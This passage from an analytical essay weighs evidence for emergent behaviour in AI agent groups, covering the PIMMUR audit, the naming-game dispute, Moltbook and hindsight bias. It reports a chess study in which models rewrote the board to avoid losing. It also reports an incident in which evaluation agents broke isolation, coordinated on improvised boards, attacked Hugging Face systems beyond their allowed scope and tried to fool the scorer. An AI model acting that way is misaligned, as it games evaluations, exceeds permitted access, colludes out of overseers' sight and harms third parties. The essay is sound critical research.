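Summerfield and colleagues find similar problems in some AI research. One study reported that language models often hacked a chess game to avoid losing, but its definition of hacking included unexpected moves, which might have been just bad moves. The label was better justified for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, than for DeepSeek R1, which did so in 8%. They also suggest testing models with a harmless story that poses an equally conflicting choice, such as which dessert to recommend, to see how much of a finding depends on the menacing details.

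The Gathering study does well by these standards because Leibo and colleagues asked a clear question, varied the conditions and measured the result. They overstate the result only in their choice of words. The claim that Facebook's chatbots learned to deceive is closer to the "water bird" anecdote, since it relies on selected conversations without a count of such cases or a comparison.

A single example can still show that something is possible. Summerfield and colleagues accept this use of anecdotes, but warn that one event may be accidental. A tennis player who wrongly calls a serve out may be cheating or may have misjudged the ball, and only repeated calls would show which. Similarly, one transcript could show that a chatbot can produce a sequence of messages that looks like a bluff, but not that training gave it a tendency to bluff.

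The ape-language projects are a warning against crediting animals with too much, but avoiding mental language altogether can lead researchers to make the opposite mistake. *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are?*, published in Asterisk, describes how scientists long refused to explain animal behaviour in terms of beliefs or intentions, partly out of a desire for rigour, and later found complex cognition in apes, crows and even octopuses.

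### When is intentional language justified?

Some ideas are hard to express without mental terms. Deceiving someone usually means trying to make them believe something the deceiver doesn't, so a definition that left out beliefs would omit an essential part. Summerfield and colleagues object that a language model can play many characters, like an actor, and that we learn little about an actor from a role as a gangster. But while a model is playing a character, that character's apparent goals may be the best guide to what the model will do.

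Intentional language can also summarise a lot of behaviour in a few words and help an observer predict what comes next. "The player tries to remove its rival" is much shorter than a list of every turn and shot, and it implies that the player will shoot mainly when its rival is in the line of fire.

One can test this prediction. Suppose a Gathering player fires in 10% of all steps, and its rival is in the line of fire in 10% of steps. An observer who knows only the overall firing rate would assign a 10% probability to a shot at every step. If the player aims at its rival, it might fire in 80% of the steps when the rival is lined up and in only 2.2% of the others. An observer who expected this would have an average loss of 0.21 bits per step instead of 0.47, on the −log₂ p measure used earlier. If the player fired equally often wherever its rival was, assuming that it was aiming would not improve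 the predictions.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *Position: We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people need new words for some machine concepts because human and machine concepts differ. A new word would have fewer misleading associations, although readers would have to learn it. Researchers could still test the predictions it implies. For Gathering, "beam-use rate" was already an accurate description. "Aggressive" would be fair if an agent's shots depended on where its rival was, but the overall firing rates can't show whether they did.

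## Do societies of language-model agents show more than their prompts contain?

The hide-and-seek agents started training with no information about what walls are for. A language model has already been trained on text about walls, parties and price wars, as well as a good deal of social science. If someone described the tag game to two language-model agents, the runner would probably wedge the box into the doorway in its first episode, without any reward or pressure from an improving chaser, because people often barricade doors in stories.

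When a group of language-model agents does something striking, the behaviour may come from the prompt (the written instructions each agent receives), from text the model was trained on, or from the way the agents affected one another. Only the last would be a discovery about the group. In the pricing experiments, changing the wording of the prompt changed the prices that the language-model sellers set. The influence of training text is harder to check, because a reader can inspect a prompt but hardly any experimenter knows everything in a model's training text.

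### A party in a simulated town

Park and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, put 25 language-model agents in a small simulated town. They gave one agent, Isabella Rodriguez, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party at Hobbs Cafe, and another, Sam, the intention to run for mayor. After two simulated days, they asked every agent whether it knew about the party and who was running. Twelve other agents had heard about Isabella's party, and five of them came. Another four had said they were interested but never planned to go, and one agent said it was too busy with an upcoming show.

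The researchers supplied the idea of the party, but they did not tell the other agents to pass on the news or turn up. The spread of the news depended on interaction, because an agent that never met anyone who knew about the party could not have heard of it. But Park and colleagues had foreseen that news might spread. They describe the spread of information as a common and well-studied phenomenon, and they tracked these two pieces of news to test for it.

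The model had also learned how people behave around parties. If asked for a short story about Isabella's plans, it would presumably have included invitations, guests and a few excuses for not coming. A set of such stories would be a useful comparison, because anything that appears in them can be explained without a society of 25 agents. The stories would be less useful for predicting which twelve agents heard about the party, since that depended on who met whom.

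### An audit of 576 studies

Many simulations since then have claimed to reproduce human social behaviour. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), in its September version, audits 576 studies from 350 papers against six requirements, whose initials give the audit its name:

- Profile: the agents have different backgrounds or characters.
- Interaction: they respond to one another, rather than to figures the researcher supplies.
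- Memory: they retain and update what they have learned.
- Minimal control: the instructions don't push them towards the expected result.
- Unawareness: they can't tell which experiment they are in.
- Realism: the researchers compare the results with data about people, not only with a theoretical model.

The audit found that 91.1% of the studies broke at least one of the six principles and only 14 satisfied them all. Most studies met the first three. Among the studies that gave enough information to judge, 46.7% met the principle of minimal control, 37.7% met unawareness and 36.1% met realism.

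The auditors wanted to know whether simulations can support claims about people, and they exempt research that is only about machines. The 91.1% figure therefore doesn't measure how often groups did something their prompts didn't contain. A study that uses identical agents and compares them only with a mathematical model breaks two of the auditors' principles, but its agents might still do something that no instruction asked for. Minimal control and unawareness are the most relevant principles here, because they concern the prompt and how the model interprets it.

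To test unawareness, the auditors gave six recent models each study's instructions and asked them to infer the study's aim. The models succeeded in 65.2% of cases. They recognised about 95% of the games in which players divide a sum of money and about 63% of coordination games, although that group had only eight studies. In a pilot review of 39 papers, earlier models had recognised 50.8%. *The PIMMUR Principles* attributes the increase to more capable models, but the larger set of studies may also have been easier to recognise. A model that can name an experiment when asked won't necessarily think about it while playing.

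The same six models judged whether the instructions steered agents towards the result, and flagged 50.6% of them. This average conceals a lot of disagreement, since GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 72% and Gemini 3.7 Flash only 27%. The auditors also compared the models with human judges on 33 simulations, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The six models scored between 0.24 and 0.61, with a mean of 0.49. If two judges each flag half the instructions, chance alone makes them agree 50% of the time, and a kappa of 0.49 means they agree about 75% of the time. The models were more inclined than people to count an assigned personality as steering, so 50.6% may be too high. It is safer to conclude that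 steering is common than that it affects half of all studies.

### Five experiments run again

The auditors also reran five published experiments with changes meant to satisfy the principles.

| Experiment | Original prompt | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | Asked for confirmation bias | Instruction removed | Share of believers fell from 56.1% to 32.8% |
| Social balance | Listed who liked whom | Agents had to infer this from conversation | Balanced groups of three fell from 60.7% to 34.4% |
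| Telephone game | Asked for accuracy in passing on a message | Instruction removed | Meaning drifted faster |
| Herd effect | Stated how many agents had chosen each answer | Agents held a discussion instead | Agents switched answers less often |
| Network growth | Stated how many friends each agent had | Agents talked one to one instead | A few agents still collected many friends |

The fake-news result is the easiest to interpret because the main change was to one passage of the prompt. The original told agents to favour information that matched their existing beliefs, and agents repeated this instruction in their reasoning before accepting the false story. Without it, they often asked for independent verification. *The PIMMUR Principles* says convergence on the false belief "largely collapsed", which is a strong description of a fall to 32.8%. When the auditors reworded the prompts, the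 gap between the two versions shrank from 23.3 percentage points to 16.1.

Social balance theory, associated with the psychologist Fritz Heider, describes groups of three. A group is balanced if all three are friends or if two friends share an enemy, and a later form of the theory also counts three mutual enemies. When the prompt listed the relationships, agents often mentioned Heider's theory in their reasoning. In the new version of the experiment, an agent with two friends who disliked each other typically noticed the tension but kept both friendships. Conversation alone made little difference to the share of balanced groups. Adding varied characters lowered it by 14 percentage points, and hiding the theory as well brought the total drop to 26 points.

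This is good evidence that recognising the theory affected the agents, but the claim that balance "vanishes" is too strong. Each agent has an opinion of each of the other two, so a group has six opinions. If a coin toss decided each one, only 5 of the 64 combinations would be balanced, or about 8%. The 34.4% balance that remained is well above that, though agents that were friendly to everyone could also have produced it.

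In the telephone game, 15 agents passed a message along a chain. The auditors found no significant difference between a version that didn't ask agents to be accurate and one that asked them to be as inaccurate as possible. However, their estimate of this difference was about ten times less precise than their estimate of the effect of removing the request for accuracy, so the two versions could have differed substantially.

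The herd-effect experiment originally tested each agent alone. The odds of an agent switching its answer were about 1.5 times as high in that version as in the new one, where it heard other agents' opinions in a discussion. This difference doesn't show that the original agents switched because they recognised the experiment, since "Ten others chose A" is clearer evidence of majority opinion than a conversation. People might also conform less if they had to work out what the majority thought.

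Network growth was the one pattern that held up in the reruns. New agents joined one at a time and chose friends, and a few agents became very popular even though no prompt specified who was popular. The number of agents with k friends fell roughly in proportion to k^(−α). With α at 2, agents with ten times as many friends are a hundred times rarer. In the reruns, α was 1.90 with the original prompt and 2.13 when agents chose friends by the impressions they formed in conversation, a difference well within the margin of error.

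But the cause may have changed. In the original theory, popular agents attract friends because they are already popular. If all the agents preferred friendly partners, the friendliest would collect the most friends even if no agent knew how popular the others were. The rerun also used 300 agents instead of 2,500, which makes it harder to tell one kind of distribution from another.

The auditors chose experiments whose full code was public and that violated either minimal control or unawareness. Four of the five results weakened, but because of how the experiments were chosen, we can't use that to estimate how many of the 576 studies would weaken in the same way.

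### Can agents agree on a name by themselves?

The most detailed dispute over what models already know concerns an experiment on conventions. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024, later published in *Science Advances*) used groups of 24 agents, all running on the same model. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked a name from a list of ten letters. Both got 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw a record of its last five rounds, but its prompt described a game of 100 rounds against "Player 2" and didn't mention a group.

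Groups of agents running on each of the four models tested agreed on one letter. With three of the models, this took at most about 15 rounds per agent. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. Flint Ashery and colleagues concluded that agents can develop conventions without anyone programming them to.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, made two objections. First, the simulation code contained a rule that narrowed an agent's options to the matching word after a success, which made later matches more likely. Second, the models might have recognised the game from their training text and reproduced the outcome described in the literature. They gave the prompt to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what it resembled. Most models identified a coordination game and gave repeating the same choice as the best move after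 a match. They were less reliable at predicting that the game would converge on a single choice, though many did predict it.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli defended the narrowing rule as standard in such experiments. They added that it treats every name alike, so it can't explain why some names win more often. They answered the second objection with several findings that need separate examination.

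#### The belief in a single partner

Flint Ashery and colleagues asked models whether the prompt described one opponent or a whole population, and the models always answered that it described one opponent. If the agents thought they had a single opponent, they can't have been deliberately acting out a story about how populations converge.

This is a good reply to the suggestion that the group result was memorised, but each agent could still have learned its habits from text. In a version with two names, Q and M, agents running on Llama 3.1 repeated a successful name 99.4% of the time in their second round and switched after a mismatch 97.3% of the time. This is close to the simple rule of choosing whatever the last partner chose.

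That rule would never produce a convention. When a Q-player meets an M-player, the first switches to M and the second to Q, so the number of agents about to choose each name stays the same. A group that started with 12 of each would still have 12 of each however many rounds it played. Agreement must therefore have come from departures from the rule, which appeared once agents had longer histories. Under the rule, an agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M should choose M next, and it did so 84.8% of the time. An agent with the opposite history should choose Q, but did so only 45.1% of the time. Departures like these let the numbers change, and in this case they favoured M.

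The calculation supports Flint Ashery and colleagues, since advice to repeat a success and copy a partner after a failure is not a recipe for group agreement. The models may also have learned from text how to respond to longer histories, such as by choosing the name they have seen most often. Even so, the agreement would arise only when many agents with such habits interacted.

#### Collective bias

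The agents' first choices between Q and M were close to even, at 49.2% and 50.8%. By the third round they chose M 56.3% of the time, and groups were more likely to adopt that name. Flint Ashery and colleagues argue that training text can't easily explain a preference that appears only through interaction and differs between models.

They are right about text that describes the experiment, because no paper on naming games says that M should beat Q. But training could have given a model a preference for certain letters that appears only after certain histories of play. The individual agents were unbiased only in the sense that they had no clear preference before their first round. A researcher could test for a later preference by showing invented histories to a single agent, without a group.

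Flint Ashery and colleagues published choice probabilities for every possible history. With two names, each past round has four possible outcomes, so a five-round memory has 4⁵ = 1,024 full histories. Someone could simulate a group from these probabilities and see whether the same name wins. If it did, the collective bias would be predictable from single agents, but only by simulation, which is what Bedau means by weak emergence.

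#### Committed minorities

Flint Ashery and colleagues also let groups settle on one name and then added agents that always chose the other. Once there were enough of these agents, the whole group switched. The reply argues that agents following a memorised script would have kept the established name, so the switch shows that the agents respond to what happens in the game.

The switch shows that the agents are responsive, but an agent that understood the game would also switch, because it does better by choosing M when its partners keep choosing M. Agents that always copied their partners would all end up choosing M even if only one agent were committed to it, because that agent would convert every Q-player it met and never switch to Q itself.

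The differences between models are harder to explain by textbook knowledge. On Llama 3, committed agents could overturn a convention when they made up 2% of the group, which means one agent in a group of 48. On Llama 2, it could take 67%. An earlier experiment with people put the threshold at about 25%. If all these models were simply applying the same knowledge, we would expect their thresholds to be closer together.

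Groups running on Llama 3.1 provide the best evidence for the reply. Some of them switched from an established name to another without any committed agents, even though every round in the agents' memories had been a success. The models' own output recommends repeating a successful choice, so recognising the game would have made this switch less likely.

Barrie and Törnberg are therefore right that the experiment can't show where the agents' individual habits came from. But a remembered textbook result doesn't explain which name won, how easily a group switched names, or why some groups switched without pressure. The reply also acknowledges that it is hard to test conclusively whether a prompt overrides what a model already knows.

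Flint Ashery and colleagues replaced the letters with random strings in one check, but this doesn't hide the structure of the game. Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a game that can't be in any model's training data, but note that it would also have to tell us something about human behaviour. *The PIMMUR Principles* proposes using models trained only on historical texts. Texts written before 1950, for example, couldn't describe the naming game, but they would still show that people copy one another. People also bring knowledge to experiments. Barrie and Törnberg cite a finding that economics students are more likely than others to reach the outcome theory predicts in coordination games.

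### Changing one thing at a time

Several papers from 2026 leave the model's knowledge in place. They keep the model and most of the prompt the same, change one part of the experiment, and measure what happens to the group.

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, test the effect of adding a single sentence to every agent's description. They first check that the simulated world works and that the outcome can rise or fall, then record a prediction and run matched simulations with and without the sentence. In a simulation of residential segregation, for example, the outcome was the rate at which white households left a neighbourhood minus the rate for Black households. A sentence that made households averse to being in a minority widened this gap more consistently than the other sentences tested. Across four simulated worlds, 12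 of 23 sentences had an effect in the predicted direction, with a 90% interval that excluded zero.

This comparison shows that a sentence changed the group's outcome, but not that interaction carried the effect. To separate the two, one can also run both versions with the agents unable to observe or influence one another. Let Y be the outcome, with a first subscript of 1 if the sentence is present and a second of 1 if the agents can interact. The part of the sentence's effect that depends on interaction is

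(Y₁₁ − Y₀₁) − (Y₁₀ − Y₀₀)

Suppose that interacting agents give 4 coins to a common fund without a particular sentence in their prompts and 7 with it, while isolated agents give 4 and 6. The sentence adds 3 coins when agents interact and 2 when they are isolated, so only 1 of the 3 coins depends on the group.

Timing can provide similar evidence. One of the worlds modelled a cascade, in which cooperation is supposed to spread as people see others cooperate. Liu and colleagues found that some sentences changed contributions in the first period, before any agent had seen what its partners did. A cascade can't explain that change, even if the final totals match the theory's predictions.

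They also found that different ways of saying an agent disliked inequality could move contributions in opposite directions, and that putting the same sentence elsewhere in the description could change its effect. A group result from one fixed prompt may therefore be due to how that prompt was worded.

In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) had twelve agents play a game in groups of four for 20 rounds. Each agent could put up to 10 points into a common fund. The game multiplied the fund by 1.6 and divided it equally, so a contributor got back only 0.4 of each point it gave. The researchers varied whether agents could discuss their plans, whether they could choose partners by reputation, and whether each was privately asked what others typically gave and what they ought to give.

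Asking these questions raised contributions on all four models tested, by between 0.58 and 1.39 points. The agents saw their earlier answers in later prompts, so questions meant to measure a social norm also encouraged cooperation. Once the questions were included, neither discussion nor partner choice consistently raised contributions. Discussion did bring the agents' views closer together. By the last three rounds, their estimates of a typical contribution had a standard deviation of 0.10 with discussion and 0.32 without. This is reasonable evidence of a group effect, because the questions were the same in both cases. The contributions themselves partly reflected the researchers' prompts, which gave each agent a randomly chosen tendency to cooperate.

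A flawed pilot turned out to be a useful check on apparent cooperation. In *Same Method, Different Task*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) had 540 agents draw supplies from what the prompt described as a shared stock. As they acknowledge, the program always granted requests in full, so no agent's choices could affect another's outcome and restraint could not help anyone.

In one version, each agent started with a reserve of 50 units and paid 20 in each of eight periods. To survive, it had to take an average of

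(8 × 20 − 50) / 8 = 13.75

units per period. Between 22% and 32% of the agents ran out, depending on the model, and none adopted a policy of always taking the maximum. Downes and colleagues suggest that the agents followed the story of a shared resource instead of the rules that actually applied. They admit that the pilot can't rule out other explanations, and an agent may simply have trusted a misleading description or got its arithmetic wrong.

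Every group running on Claude finished with exactly 30 units in stock because it had emptied the store, and the restocking rule then added a tenth of whatever was missing from a full store of 300. The identical totals could easily be mistaken for a shared norm of restraint, but simple scripted agents that took too much also ended up with 30.

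## Have agents on real networks produced group behaviour nobody planned?

Researchers running a simulation write the prompts and can rerun the experiment with one sentence changed. Nobody has that control over agents on a real network, but such a network is also less likely to have been built to produce the result. Two cases from 2026 attracted wide attention. In one, people may have written or directed much of the striking behaviour, while in the other, agents organised themselves even though their developer meant to keep them apart.

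### A social network for agents

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a forum where only AI agents could post. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that prompts an agent at intervals to check the site and decide whether to post. Within days, agents appeared to be discussing their own consciousness, drafting manifestos against humanity, inventing a secret language and founding Crustafarianism, a religion about crustaceans.

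People could easily have been behind these posts. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) recounts that the security company Wiz found the site's database open to anyone, and that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed. The news site 404 Media found that people could post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most popular screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site.

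Li tried to separate human-directed agents from autonomous ones by their timing. OpenClaw agents check Moltbook on a schedule, at most once every four hours, whereas a person can tell an agent to post at any moment. Li therefore measured how irregular each account's posts were:

CoV = (standard deviation of the intervals between posts) / (average interval)

CoV stands for coefficient of variation. An account whose posts are 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours apart has a CoV of 0.18, and one whose posts are 1, 1, 2 and 12 hours apart has a CoV of 1.16. Among the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% had a CoV below 0.5, which Li counts as autonomous, and 54.8% had a CoV above 1, which Li counts as human-influenced. The other 82% of the site's accounts had too few posts to classify.

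*Autoreflection* (2026) accepts that very regular posting shows automation but objects that irregular posting doesn't show a human author. An agent may reply when someone mentions it, run out of paid computing, or decide not to post. If its owner's laptop is off for a day, its posts might be 4, 4, 4 and 28 hours apart, which gives a CoV of 1.04 without any human prompting. Even an agent that never misses a check can look irregular. If it posts at each check with probability p, its long-run CoV is

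√(1 − p)

so an agent that posts at half of its checks would have a CoV of 0.71, too high for Li's autonomous group.

Regular posting is also ambiguous. The accounts Li classed as autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day, nearly twice the limit of one post per four-hour check, so many were probably running on another timer. A timer shows that software sent the post, but a person may still have chosen its content. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that owners write the files that determine an agent's beliefs, style and topics. If an owner told an agent to preach Crustafarianism and then left it alone, Li's method could class the agent as autonomous.

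Li's main check on the method was a 44-hour shutdown, after which every agent had to log in again. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the accounts that posted were irregular, against 36.9% overall. Li says this is because people brought their own agents back first. But Li also explains the rise in regular agents' share to 47.9% over the following days by saying that regular agents came back first, because they needed no manual work. These explanations contradict each other, so the shutdown supports the method less than Li suggests. Li also acknowledges having no set of posts of known origin.

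### Where the famous themes came from

Li looked for the first account to post on each of six themes. The accounts that started the consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency themes posted at irregular intervals. The timing of the account that posted the first anti-human manifesto fell in the middle range, and Li couldn't classify the first accounts for the other two themes by timing. Li concludes that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven" and stresses that none began with a clearly autonomous account.

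With only four classified originators, this is not much evidence. If someone picked four of the classified accounts at random, the chance that none would be autonomous is

(1 − 0.153)⁴ = 0.51

so the result would be about as likely as not even if autonomous accounts were no less inclined to start a theme.

Li's other evidence is that these themes became rarer after the shutdown, when owners had to reconnect their agents. Anti-human posts fell to about a seventh of their earlier share. But the fifth theme, the phrase "my human", also fell, to about a quarter of its earlier share. Li attributes that phrase to Moltbook's own instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with, and thinks the shutdown disrupted those suggestions. A theme can therefore decline for reasons other than people no longer prompting it.

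Better timing data might not settle who was responsible for a particular post. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) conjectures that any post that looks autonomous could have come from a private instruction. It allows for exceptions, such as a reply to breaking news that appears faster than a person could have written the instruction. Li's claim that people drove the famous themes is plausible, given how open the site was to people, but it remains unproven.

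### Did Moltbook's agents influence one another?

Even if autonomous agents had written every post, they might have had little influence on one another. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that the overall content of the site soon stabilised, but individual agents adapted little to one another or to feedback, and no lasting leaders or shared points of reference emerged. The evidence on feedback is mixed, since *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites work in which agents shifted towards the kinds of posts that received upvotes.

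*Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026) looked for a slower kind of group effect, in which changes in the meaning of words build up over time. The average correlation between these changes from week to week was 0.167 on Moltbook and 0.313 on Reddit, a forum used by people. Shuffling Moltbook's weeks would often give an average as high as the real one (p = 0.41), so the order of the changes seemed not to matter there, although it did on Reddit.

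Li also found that only about 1% of the links between commenters were mutual, compared with 20–30% in human social networks. The true figure is probably higher, because Li had collected only 11.6% of the comments, and a link counts as mutual only if the sample includes a comment in each direction.

Some apparent group activity may have had a single organiser. Four accounts wrote nearly a third of the comments in Li's data, almost all of them on one day. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. *MoltGraph* (2026) found one account on the social network X linked to 2,328 Moltbook agents, while the account with the next most links had four. Agreement among hundreds of agents therefore can't be assumed to mean that they reached the same view separately.

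### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent has to exploit a specified weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work in isolation. Instead, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to parts of its live systems.

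These numbers come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff from METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. From a sample of messages, they estimated that the agents in these transcripts produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. This largely settled the question of who wrote the posts, which is a problem in every study of Moltbook.

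The evidence has other weaknesses. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the report notes any omission that matters to its conclusions. The transcripts were far too long to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that same model. METR found errors in the model's analysis and couldn't rule out that it had misled the investigators.

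The board clearly affected what agents did. Of 533 agents that were using it before the attack and were still active, over 90% joined in. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. Agents also obtained information that none could have obtained alone. Scoring began only after an agent had stopped, so an agent could not watch its own work being scored, but some agents passed information about their scoring to those still running.

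Moltbook was designed for agents to interact, but researchers found little lasting influence between them. OpenAI tried to keep the agents in its evaluation apart, and they still organised large projects. A likely reason for the difference is that OpenAI's agents shared a problem, so one agent's discovery could help hundreds of others, while many Moltbook agents had nothing comparable to gain from one another.

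### What the agents were trying to do

The shared problem came partly from the tasks. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model has ever solved, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, and some of these may be impossible. The unsolved tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part. An agent that couldn't solve its task honestly and had plenty of time left had good reason to look for another way.

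OpenAI describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online, but METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, in the hope of fooling it. Agents on the board had already found a general way to produce the correct flag, but they thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI hadn't included such a check.

To study motives, METR had its analysis agents label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

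| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Wider access to infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The analysis, which allowed only one main motive per agent, labelled it as the scorer for about 60% of agents and as solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. METR didn't check these labels closely and says the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The figures support METR's account of the typical agent but also suggest that OpenAI's account is partly right.

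### In what sense was the attack unforeseen?

The evaluation scored agents on their tasks, so it did not directly reward sending messages or attacking Hugging Face. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, although several of them thought they had already ruined their chances of succeeding.

OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes this taught them to look for collaborators in general. In rare cases during training, agents used improvised channels without permission, and OpenAI says that training then reinforced this behaviour. In one of the training runs behind the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but the more serious kinds rose sharply. The reward could strengthen a behaviour without specifying it, as with blocking the door in the tag game.

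Both the messaging and the attack were unintended. OpenAI wanted the agents to work separately, and the instructions limited them to the specified weakness. Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds, and at least one refused to take part for that reason.

Whether the behaviour was unpredicted depends on who was supposed to predict it. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, lists five things she had been wrong about, including how many agents were involved, how much they messaged and how interested they were in the scorer (*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, 2026). For example, she had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately. But she wrote the list afterwards, and her expectations were about an attack she already knew had happened, so they don't show what she would have predicted before the agents started.

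Some people at OpenAI had much better information. In May, an agent in training left a note asking other agents for a file, and others soon found such notes and added their own. Later that month, an internal team noticed activity on a message board. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents in an ExploitGym evaluation that were using another improvised board, but they decided the run didn't need to stop. After an outage, OpenAI replaced the affected system, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents were communicating again by the next day.

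Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes such events as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the importance of the messaging. The internal records anticipated the July coordination in that they documented smaller versions of it, but they reported what agents had already done rather than predicting what agents would do next and how likely it was.

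OpenAI calls the incident the result of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". That may be fair for the scale of the attack, but anyone who knew about the May and June message boards would have had good reason to expect another in July. Even the choice of target had a precedent, since agents in training had used exposed Hugging Face credentials in May. Some of the details may have been unpredictable, though. Another message board appeared about five hours before the main one but was used much less, and it is hard to see how anyone could have predicted which would catch on.

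### What a field case leaves open

The July incident is strong evidence that agents can organise themselves against their instructions without an experiment designed to make them do so. As METR understands it, the research model was not a "model organism", a model that researchers deliberately train to demonstrate dangerous behaviour. The setting was still unusual because OpenAI had switched off safeguards that it uses in its products. In later tests, agents were far less likely to break into infrastructure when they had a normal product's instructions and software.

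The incident is much weaker evidence of how often this happens. The 700 agents read the same board and recruited one another, so they are closer to one run than to 700. The boards in May and June show that the messaging was not a single accident, but they were not fully independent repeats, because the research model had trained during the period when agents could use such a board.

It is also hard to tell which design choice mattered most. The agents had impossible tasks, large budgets, a shared system where they could leave messages, and earlier training in collaboration. The link between unsolved tasks and messaging suggests that impossible tasks contributed, but the other conditions were present too. Running the evaluation again with only solvable tasks, or without the shared system, could separate their effects, as in the hide-and-seek ablations. METR couldn't do this with the research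 model because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident, and METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour originated in training.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate how the motives behind the most serious ones arose. Measuring how common this kind of group behaviour is would also require logging comparable runs in which agents could have contacted one another but didn't.

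## How well do people predict results before seeing them?

Ajeya Cotra's list of things she had been wrong about and the hide-and-seek designers' recollections both date from after the events. Honest people can get such accounts wrong, because learning how something turned out changes what they think they would have expected. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and it makes past results look more predictable than they were. A researcher who wants attention, however, has a reason to make them look less predictable.

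### How knowing the outcome changes the estimate

Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, first published in 1975, reports three experiments with students in Israel. In the first, students read a passage of about 150 words on a historical event or a patient in therapy and gave a probability for each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups read the same passage with a final sentence that stated an outcome as fact. The stated outcome was different for each group, so three of the four got a false one.

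One passage described a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The English-speaking students gave these average probabilities:

| Outcome | Students told no outcome | Students told that this outcome had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

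In six versions of an experiment by Fischhoff, students thought an outcome was more likely if they had read that it happened, even when it hadn't. The effect appeared in all 24 comparisons and averaged 10.8 percentage points. Only about 2% of the students who had read an outcome called it certain.

The students also judged the relevance of the evidence differently depending on which outcome they had read about. Hebrew-speaking students who had read of a British victory gave a relevance rating of 5.78 out of 7 to a sentence about British officers learning caution only after sharp reverses. Those who had read of a Gurkha victory rated it 4.11. In the same way, someone who knows that the seekers climbed into forts will pick out the two ramps as the important detail in the rules of hide-and-seek.

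In the second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still gave that outcome 9.2 points more, on average, than students who hadn't known it. In the third, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who did not know the outcome. Those who had read an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who hadn't.

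A designer trying to recall what they expected is doing something like the second task, and a reader deciding what the designers should have foreseen is doing something like the third. An outsider who calls box surfing obvious may therefore make much the same error.

Reading that an outcome had happened raised the odds people gave it, and the increase was largest when the outcome had seemed unlikely. In one of the therapy cases, students who had read no outcome gave one possibility a 6.3% chance. Students who had read that it happened, and were trying to ignore this, gave it 19.6%. Measured as −log₂ p, the surprise falls from 4.0 bits to 2.4. Most behaviours that become famous had seemed unlikely, and people's recollections of what they expected are least reliable for such outcomes.

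People even misremember forecasts they actually made. For *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974), Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people just before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union to estimate the chances of events such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Two weeks to six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates. They overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened, and underestimated those for events they believed hadn't. Many events they had called very unlikely did happen, but they remembered almost none of these mistakes.

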